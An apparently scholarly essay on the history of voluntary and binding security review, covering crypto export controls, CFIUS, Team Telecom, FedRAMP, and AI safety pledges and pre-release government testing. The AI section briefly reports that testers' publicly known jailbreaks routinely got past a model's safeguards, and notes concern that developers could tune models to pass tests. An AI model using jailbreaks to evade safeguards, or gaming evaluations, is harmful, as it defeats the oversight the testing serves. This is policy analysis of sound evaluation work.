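The NSA had more success controlling encryption products. Export law classed nearly all encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and approval could take months. Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions of each product, so it often sold Americans the same products, with weak encryption or none.

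In 1977 President Carter told the Defense and Commerce Departments to write a joint policy on cryptography. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* records that they could not agree and sent in separate proposals, because Defense wanted to keep the controls and Commerce wanted to reduce them.

Officials bargained with companies even under binding rules. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but that was far too slow for an agency sorting through thousands of intercepted messages. In 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key-recovery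 systems. It gave up on this arrangement before the two years were over and allowed 56-bit exports generally in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court instead. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read and write, on the internet. Officials insisted that publishing source code electronically required a licence, though the government did not claim that it could stop anyone from printing it on paper. MIT Press had already published the code of PGP, a program for encrypting email, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read. Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it takes place.

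A federal trial court agreed with him in 1996, and so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did. The government issued new export rules in January 2000 and, according to Diffie and Landau, persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. Mark and Scher (2025) stress in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent and that the constitutional status of software remains unsettled.

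Congress was also moving to limit the government's discretion over encryption exports. In 1999 a bill to do so passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, but one that let officials keep the control they would have lost under a statute.

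Under the rules of 14 January 2000, a company could export a mass-market encryption product after a one-time government review. If it heard nothing within thirty days, it could ship, although officials could ask for more time on rather vague grounds. Anyone posting free source code only had to notify the government. In July 2000, after the European Union had dropped its internal controls, the administration let companies export to EU members and several other countries without waiting for the review to finish.

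Bernstein's lawsuit was one reason for the change, but probably not the main one. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, foreign companies were ready to sell it, and volunteers around the world were writing free programs that export officials could not stop. The government also bought a lot of commercial software and wanted it to be secure. The voluntary review of papers played no part in the settlement.

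### Why the biologists' review lasted longer

Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most, though some of what happened within each case helps.

NIH could punish researchers by withdrawing their grants. In 1981 it did this to Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who had tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without permission. The NSA had no such power over most cryptographers, though it tried to get it. From 1977 the NSF sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of the work of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results, and eventually got his grant from the NSF. The award letter required him to report anything that might need classification and to withhold it for up to sixty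 days while it was reviewed. When Ronald Rivest of MIT applied for a grant, the university objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version. But funding does not explain why drug companies with no grants asked NIH for approval, or why cryptographers sent the NSA hundreds of papers.

Agreement about the risk better explains how the two systems began. Biologists had warned of the danger themselves and could debate the evidence in public. When many of them concluded that they had overestimated the danger, NIH could relax the rules without abandoning the system. The NSA could not show cryptographers most of its reasons, and many cryptographers thought that restricting their research was the greater risk. Inman later moved toward their view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that, facing the same choice again, he would have wanted to know how soon strong encryption could be available to protect private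 as well as government information.

The biologists' rules were also public. A scientist could look up the containment level for an experiment, and a company or city council could adopt the whole document without asking NIH. This is the best explanation for why the guidelines spread beyond the people they bound. Cryptographers had no similar document. Before the 1977 conference, Hellman had tried to avoid conflict with the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to stay away from. The later scheme included a promise of explanations to individual authors, which helped them but gave outsiders no rule to follow.

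The kind of knowledge involved probably limited what any review could do. NIH could let scientists publish everything they learned because it was trying to contain organisms, while the NSA was trying to contain ideas. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because authors sent their work to the journal and the agency at the same time. Even an earlier review might have come too late. After *Scientific American* described the RSA system in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Ten years later the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli computer scientists' method for proving one's identity without revealing a secret. They had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States in the summer of 1986. American colleagues called the NSA, which seems to have intervened on the researchers'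 side, and the government withdrew the order within two days.

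## US national security review of foreign investment, telecoms and cloud services, 1975 to 2022

The federal committee that reviews foreign investment started in 1975 with no power to stop a deal. Notifying it was voluntary, and companies sent in hundreds of notices. After 1988, a foreign company that bought an American one without notifying the committee risked having the president order it to sell the business, even years later. Cryptographers who skipped the NSA's review of their papers faced no penalty. Federal agencies also built up reviews of telecoms licences and cloud computing services without a specific statute, and these reviews later gained a firmer legal basis as well.

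### A committee that could only monitor

By 1975 the oil-exporting countries of OPEC were buying American shares and government bonds so quickly that some people suspected political motives. President Ford responded with an executive order creating the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials from several departments, chaired by the Treasury. Its aim, according to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions".

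The order (National Archives, *Executive Order 11858*, 1975) required the committee to study trends, advise on consultations with foreign governments that planned large investments, and review any investment that might have major implications for the national interest. It gave the committee no power to block a deal. Some officials doubted that agencies could collect the data the order called for, and Congress settled the question with a statute in 1976. The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

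The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) became more active in the 1980s, mostly at the Defense Department's request, and officials found other ways to influence deals. When a Japanese company bid for an American maker of specialty steel in 1983, the department classified the metals, which were used in military aircraft, and the bidder withdrew. Two years later, another Japanese company bought a maker of military ball bearings after agreeing to keep production in the United States. In 1987, a French firm bought an American company's computer division after the seller took over the division's classified contracts. The Defense Department could secure these outcomes because it was an important customer and controlled the classified information. They would have been much harder to obtain from a company that did no military work.

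### Fujitsu and the power to block

In October 1986 Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, announced it would buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker with military customers. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu dropped the plan in March 1987. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled Schlumberger, but political concern at the time was about Japan.

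The government had got its way by objecting, but members of Congress worried that it could not have done more. Unless regulators found a problem under antitrust, environmental or securities law, the president could stop a foreign takeover only by declaring a national emergency. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover if there was credible evidence that the new owner might act in a way that threatened national security and if other laws were inadequate to deal with the threat.

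The Reagan administration had fought over the amendment's wording. An early version also covered "essential commerce", which officials thought would turn a security review into an economic one. This was one reason Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill containing it. Congress removed the phrase. It also left out joint ventures and licensing agreements, and it did not define national security. The amendment did not mention CFIUS either. Reagan assigned the reviews to the committee by executive order that December, 13 years after Ford had created it, so the committee still had no statutory basis even though the power to block deals now did.

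### Why companies file

The Treasury's 1991 regulations made filing essentially voluntary. A company could notify CFIUS of its deal, and the committee then had 30 days to review it. If concerns remained, the committee could investigate for up to 45 days, after which the president had 15 days to decide. A deal that cleared the process gained a "safe harbor", CFIUS's term for protection from later unwinding unless the company had misled the committee. A company that did not file could be forced to sell, with no time limit.

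Filing was therefore a kind of insurance, and officials could remind companies that they needed it. Any agency on the committee could submit a notice on a company's behalf, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Trade* (2005) that none had ever done so. Instead, when an agency spotted an unfiled deal, committee staff contacted the companies and encouraged them to file. The practice continued in 2025, when CFIUS looked into 90 unfiled deals, opened official inquiries into 62 of them and requested filings for nine, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

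GAO's findings also suggest that companies mostly wanted certainty before they paid for a purchase. Between 1997 and 2004 the committee sometimes let companies withdraw a notice and file again later, which gave officials more time. In 16 cases where the purchase had not yet gone through, the companies refiled within four months, some on the same day. Two companies that had already completed their purchases took nine months and a year. Two others that had completed their purchases never refiled, although some agencies still had concerns. One of them had still not refiled four years after its second withdrawal. If companies had felt a duty to be reviewed, the date of the purchase should not have mattered so much. They seem to have thought a forced sale was unlikely once a purchase was complete. By 2005 a president had ordered only one such sale, in 1990, when George H. W. Bush told a Chinese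 state aerospace company to sell an aircraft parts maker in Seattle.

Companies also objected when the government made its clearance of deals less final. In 2006 the French company Alcatel got approval to buy Lucent, whose research arm, Bell Labs, did sensitive work. The approval came with an agreement that let CFIUS reopen the case, and even reverse its decision, if the companies materially failed to comply. Until then companies had understood clearance to be final. American and international business groups protested, because companies had been submitting deals for review voluntarily in return for a final decision.

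### Private bargains

Much of the review takes place before it formally begins. Companies show officials their plans in advance, in talks that have no deadline. This lets companies deal with objections without publicity, which matters to those whose share price might fall on news of an investigation. Officials get more time than the formal process allows. Under the committee's rules in the early 2000s, agencies were to raise concerns by day 23 of the 30-day review, and one defense official told GAO that analysts had between three and ten days to study a deal.

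Agencies also negotiated mitigation agreements, which set conditions for the companies. A typical agreement might limit which employees could see sensitive work or require a government-approved security officer. Exon-Florio did not provide for these agreements. The Congressional Research Service describes their basis in statute as uncertain and untested in court, and companies that wanted clearance had little reason to challenge it.

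The early agreements were weak. GAO examined two of them in 2002 and found that they lacked either a timetable or a penalty for missing it, and did not name the offices that would check compliance. One company had missed its deadline. Three agreements from 2003 to 2005 were more specific, but a dispute within the committee had weakened one of them. The Defense Department was worried about its supply of specialised circuits for drones and encryption devices. The Treasury regarded this concern as a matter of industrial policy rather than national security and would not let the agreement mention CFIUS, so a strong enforcement clause was removed.

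The argument over the circuits was partly about who ran the review. The Treasury office that staffed the committee was also responsible for promoting foreign investment. It preferred a narrow definition of national security, based on factors such as classified contracts, export-controlled technology and specific intelligence about the buyer. The Defense, Justice and Homeland Security Departments wanted a broader one. The Treasury told GAO that the committee aired every issue fully and had always reached consensus. Companies had no published definition, so they could not easily tell which view would prevail in their case.

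People outside the deal had even less information. CFIUS kept filings confidential, and a notice from a shareholder or other third party did not count as an official one. Congress received a report only if a case reached the president. Of the eight investigations between 1997 and 2004, two reached the president and six ended with a withdrawal.

### Dubai Ports World and the 2007 Act

This lack of information became a political problem in 2006. Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, was buying P&O, a British company that ran commercial operations at six American ports. CFIUS had discussed the deal with the company before the filing and cleared it in the 30-day review, without an investigation. Many members of Congress thought this was illegal, because a 1992 amendment required an investigation if the buyer acted for a foreign government and the deal could affect national security.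 The committee agreed that the buyer was government-controlled, but it had already concluded that the deal could not affect national security, so it considered an investigation unnecessary.

The committee's reading of the amendment was defensible, but many members of Congress learned of it only after the result had angered them. Clearance protected the company from action by the president but not from opposition in Congress. Dubai Ports World sold the American operations to a unit of the insurer AIG, which had no experience of running ports, and members introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment that session.

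The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of July 2007 mainly wrote CFIUS's existing practice into law and made the committee easier for Congress to oversee. It put CFIUS into statute, 32 years after Ford's order, and gave mitigation agreements a clear legal basis. One agency had to take the lead in negotiating and monitoring each agreement. Senior officials had to certify to Congress that a cleared deal raised no unresolved security concerns, and Congress received annual reports and, on request, briefings on cleared deals. Filing remained voluntary.

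### What a company must be told

In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site, without seeking approval beforehand. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction and restricted its access to the land, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis observed in 2014 that the government typically gave companies no information, classified or not, about the basis for such decisions.

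Ralls sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the dismissal in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). It held that Ralls had acquired property rights under state law when it bought the wind farms, and had not waived them by failing to ask for approval. The government therefore could not take the property without due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees. According to the summary in Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the government had to let Ralls see the unclassified evidence behind the president's order and respond to it.

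*Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) notes that the ruling was the first in which a federal court considered what due process requires of CFIUS. It came 26 years after Exon-Florio, perhaps because few companies had reason to sue. Most of those that ran into trouble withdrew, which left them with no presidential order to challenge. Even after the ruling, courts could not review the president's judgement that a deal threatened national security. Officials could also withhold classified evidence, so a company might answer everything it had seen and still not know the real objection.

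### The first mandatory filings

Chinese investment in American technology companies led Congress to pass the next statute, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. Until then, a foreign investor could take a minority stake in a sensitive company, sit on its board and see its technology without coming under CFIUS's jurisdiction, if it did not gain control. The Act extended that jurisdiction to such stakes in companies dealing with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to property deals near military bases and other sensitive sites.

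For the first time, some investors had to file with CFIUS. This applied to certain deals involving critical technology, initially through a pilot programme, and to deals in which an investor with substantial foreign government ownership took a substantial stake in one of these sensitive companies. The final regulations of 2020 set the thresholds at 49% for the government's share of the investor and 25% for the investor's share of the company. Investors could use a declaration, a form of no more than five pages that CFIUS had to answer within 30 days. The Act also extended the first stage of a full review from 30 to 45 days and authorised filing fees. The Treasury exempted certain investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from some of the new coverage.

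Mandatory filing began 43 years after the committee was created and 30 years after the president gained the power to block deals, but it did not replace voluntary filing. CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025, of which 51 were mandatory.

The number of full notices has varied a good deal. The figures below come from GAO's *Foreign Investments* for the earliest years, and from GAO's 2005 report, the Congressional Research Service and CFIUS for later years. Companies that withdrew and refiled may appear twice.

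| Period | Notices | Average per year | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 to December 1994 | 918 | 147 | 15 |
| 1997 to 2004 | 470 | 59 | 8 |
| 2009 to 2017 | 1,179 | 131 | 561 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 1,854 | 232 | 1,010 |

The drop in the late 1990s may mean that companies had learned which deals did not interest the committee. Most foreign investors have never filed. In 2017 there were about 2,600 foreign investments in the United States, roughly 40% of them purchases of existing businesses, and CFIUS received 237 notices. If filing is a norm, it applies to deals with some plausible connection to security.

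The rise in investigations is more striking. Before 2005 officials avoided them for fear of discouraging investors. The 2007 Act made investigations standard for buyers controlled by foreign governments and for deals involving critical infrastructure, unless senior officials found no threat. Presidents had still blocked only five deals by early 2020. Companies more often changed or abandoned their plans. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of 207 notices, refiled 51 of those and abandoned the other ten deals, some for commercial reasons and some because they and CFIUS could not agree on conditions. Steptoe, another law firm, calculates that CFIUS attached conditions to about 12% of notices that year, down from 23% in 2022.

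### Team Telecom

A foreign-owned telecoms company faced a less orderly review. It needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, to carry calls between the United States and other countries or to land an undersea cable. In 1997, as the United States opened its telecoms market under a world trade agreement, the FCC said it would defer to the executive branch on national security and law enforcement. It began sending applications with significant foreign ownership to a group of officials who became known as Team Telecom. The group's members eventually came mainly from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security Departments. It had no charter and no binding deadline for finishing a review.

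Applicants cooperated because the FCC normally waited for the group's answer before it acted. The group's officials wanted to be sure, for example, that police could carry out lawful wiretaps and that foreign governments could not obtain customers' records. They negotiated written assurances on such points, and the FCC made compliance a condition of the licence. Breaches could therefore be penalised, while the early CFIUS agreements often carried no penalty.

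Companies complained mainly about delay and uncertainty. They could not tell how long a review would last or what was holding it up, and officials might send several rounds of questions that differed from one applicant to the next. A competitor without foreign owners did not go through the review, so it could get its licence and start selling while the foreign-owned company waited. The most extreme delay was in one of the most sensitive cases, that of China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned carrier. It applied in 2011, the executive branch recommended refusal in 2018, and the FCC refused the licence in 2019.

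The FCC proposed deadlines in 2016, but the main change came in April 2020, when concern about Chinese carriers was high. President Trump's Executive Order 13913 turned the group into a formal committee, chaired by the attorney general, with the secretaries of defense and homeland security as the other members. The order gave the committee 120 days for an initial review and another 90 if it needed a closer review. The FCC adopted matching rules later that year and then standard questions, so that applicants could prepare their answers in advance.

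The reform came about 23 years after the FCC's 1997 decision and gave applicants much of what they had asked for. Officials kept some control over the timetable, because the 120-day period began only when the chair considered the applicants' answers complete. The reform was also easier to reverse than the CFIUS statutes because it rested on an executive order.

### FedRAMP

Before using a cloud service, which runs on a supplier's computers rather than the agency's own, a federal agency had to check that it was secure. If every agency did this separately, a supplier might go through much the same examination many times. In December 2011 the White House budget office issued a memorandum setting up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to give agencies a common security standard and let them reuse one another's assessments.

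The memorandum was addressed to agencies, and no company had to take part. But FedRAMP authorisation quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, according to Tillipman's *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). Suppliers with only private customers could ignore it. Small companies had more difficulty, because the process was expensive and they usually had to find an agency to sponsor them before they could win much federal business.

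Congress wrote the programme into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, 11 years after the memorandum. It acted without pressure from a scandal comparable to Dubai Ports World. Agencies already depended on FedRAMP, and the Act strengthened the programme's original purpose by requiring them to presume that an existing authorisation was adequate.

Tillipman regards this as a common life cycle for federal security standards, and argues that federal purchasing could turn AI review into a requirement too. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors developed similarly, from a 2010 executive order on sensitive information to a clause in defence contracts. But the progression is not automatic. Contractors lobbied against the certification, narrowed it and delayed it for years, partly because they knew what the Pentagon was asking for. FedRAMP's suppliers also had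 a public standard to work from, whereas a foreign investor often had to ask CFIUS privately what would satisfy it.

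## Pledges and testing agreements for AI models, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, where Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded each of them to let officials test new models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had reached such an agreement with the leading developers. Sunak had much less leverage than CFIUS or the federal agencies that bought cloud services, because the British government had no power over the release of models and little jurisdiction over the mostly American companies.

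Sunak announced in June that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and his staff then had to work out what that meant. They asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have wanted them too. Officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request. They had decided that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than getting the weights, since they couldn't test anything without the companies' cooperation.

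### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), but the commitments did not give government staff a right to test the models. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

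The pledges changed slightly between rounds. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the July text covered only models more powerful than those already available, such as GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it also applied to companies well behind the frontier. Both versions were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) calls the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises, and no official was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

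A binding requirement followed on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop very large models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

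This duty had legal force because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But companies only had to report information, not hand over the model, and the government could not delay a release because it disliked a report. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but had not finished it when President Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. If the regulation had been final, his officials would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it. Nobody formally cancelled the voluntary pledges, so they outlasted the only binding federal requirement of the period.

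Three days after Biden's order, Sunak closed an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. The written version, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more cautiously worded. It is an unsigned statement by the British chair, and it names ten countries, the European Union and ten company participants, which "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated companies' models before and after release. No company committed to giving a specific model to a specific government, or to doing so by a specific date.

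### Seoul and the first American agreements

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more exact promise. Sixteen of them, including Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework had to contain. Each company would name the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

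Companies promised not to release a dangerous model, but each set its own threshold for danger and judged whether its model had crossed it. Governments had a smaller role, since companies were to consider outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, "as appropriate". The only firm deadline was for publishing the framework.

Government testing in the United States began with two agreements in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.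 AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

The institute's future looked doubtful after Trump won the 2024 election, since many Republicans saw it as an obstacle to growth. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and assigns CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign rules. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

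Companies also kept cooperating. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both governments tested the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. The testing had continued after a change of officials, but this is weaker evidence of a norm than such continuity usually is, because the new officials had their own reason to keep testing. They wanted to know what American and Chinese models could do, whatever they thought of safety regulation.

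### What an evaluation involved

The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the institutes had access for "a limited period" before the model's release on 22 October. They asked the model questions with known answers, gave it software tools and multi-step tasks, and had scientists examine its work. They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

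The model solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that the American testers tried got past the model's safeguards, and the British testers also got past them routinely. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic received the findings before the release and went ahead with it. Neither institute could have stopped the release or made Anthropic repair the safeguards first.

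The public saw a summary four weeks after the release. The two institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, and the British institute withheld its biology results for both models. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal agencies helped the American team test o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version they received had trouble using software tools, so the testers adjusted their methods and made no claims about other versions. Tests shortly before launch will often have this problem, because the developer may still be changing the model.

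How long it takes to test a model depends on how much the testers want to know. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. A more careful examination, in which staff devise new ways of attacking the model, takes another week or two. The most thorough tests take several weeks and may include experiments on whether people do a harmful task better with the model's help. The institute writes and approves its experiments in advance so that it can start as soon as it gets access.

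Testers also need more than the product customers will use. The institute wants a version of the model without safeguards, because a clever attacker may get around them. It also wants to be able to train the model further, and it asks for technical discussions with the company's own testers.

The tests usually ran on the company's computers, so the company might be able to watch them. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the questions could adjust its model to pass. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the British tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers did not type classified information into the models. Instead, they could ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer from the answer whether the model could help with a dangerous one.

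### Britain's institute and the missing bill

The UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, is the clearest case of a testing body without a statute. It grew out of a task force that Sunak set up in 2023. It had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. It could not compel a company to provide a model, answer a question or act on a finding.

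Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and added that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. Bank of England supervisors had also relied on good relations, but a merchant bank needed the Bank at least as much as the Bank needed its cooperation. UK AISI needed the developers more than they needed it, because the free expert testing and public credibility it could offer them were useful but not essential.

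The institute often did not publish its results or what companies had done about them, citing security and intellectual property, so its influence is hard to judge. Anthropic says the British and American testers found weaknesses that it then repaired. There is no obvious reason to doubt this, but companies are more likely to publicise advice they took than advice they ignored.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, which could have required them to share information with the institute. Labour won, but the proposal had not reached Parliament by January 2025. Later that year, Computing's *IT Essentials* quoted a Labour source who had told the *Guardian* that the bill was "properly in the background". The institute continued to work by agreement with companies. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*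 reports that it later secured access from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute in September 2026.

### Whether companies kept their word

The first public dispute was over access. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the British institute test its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had recently released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not satisfy every country separately and that Meta dealt mainly with the American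 institute.

It is not clear that any company had broken a promise, because Sunak's phrase "early or priority access" was vague and the Bletchley statement promised nothing specific. In their replies, neither Clark nor Clegg claimed to have done what Sunak announced, or treated pre-release testing in Britain as an obligation for their companies. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the missing access, officials answered that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both let the institute test a model before launch.

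Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company received one point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had complied. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

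The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, which they did through their agreements with the US institute.

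These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly say nothing about how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, largely because companies that made no such products got full marks. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour, since many signatories might have done the same things without them. It does show that nearly half of what the companies had promised could not be confirmed by an outsider. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each kind of company, and public reports on how each company has met them.

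Google drew the sharpest complaint, for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing detailed information on its safety tests for more than a month. Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google's statement did not address the question, although the company had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. That July a member of parliament asked the British government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the British institute was discussing the subject with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

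In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its pledge (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI (2025) organised and published the letter. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned that a dangerous race could follow if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments.

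The complaint about late publication was stronger than the one about testing. The Seoul text calls for public transparency, except for sensitive information, and a month is a long time for the public to use a model without seeing its safety test results. But the text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. It also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Still, Google insisted that it had complied, rather than answering that the pledge was voluntary, and so at least conceded that people were entitled to ask. On this evidence, publishing safety information was closer to a norm in 2025 than pre-release testing in Britain had been a year earlier.

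### One practice becomes law

Safety frameworks entered binding law in both the EU and the United States within about 16 months of the Seoul summit. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most powerful models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Under its safety chapter, each signatory must write a framework much like the one promised at Seoul. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act.

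| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow it | Write, publish and follow it | Write and follow it, and give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed to manage the risk |
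| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

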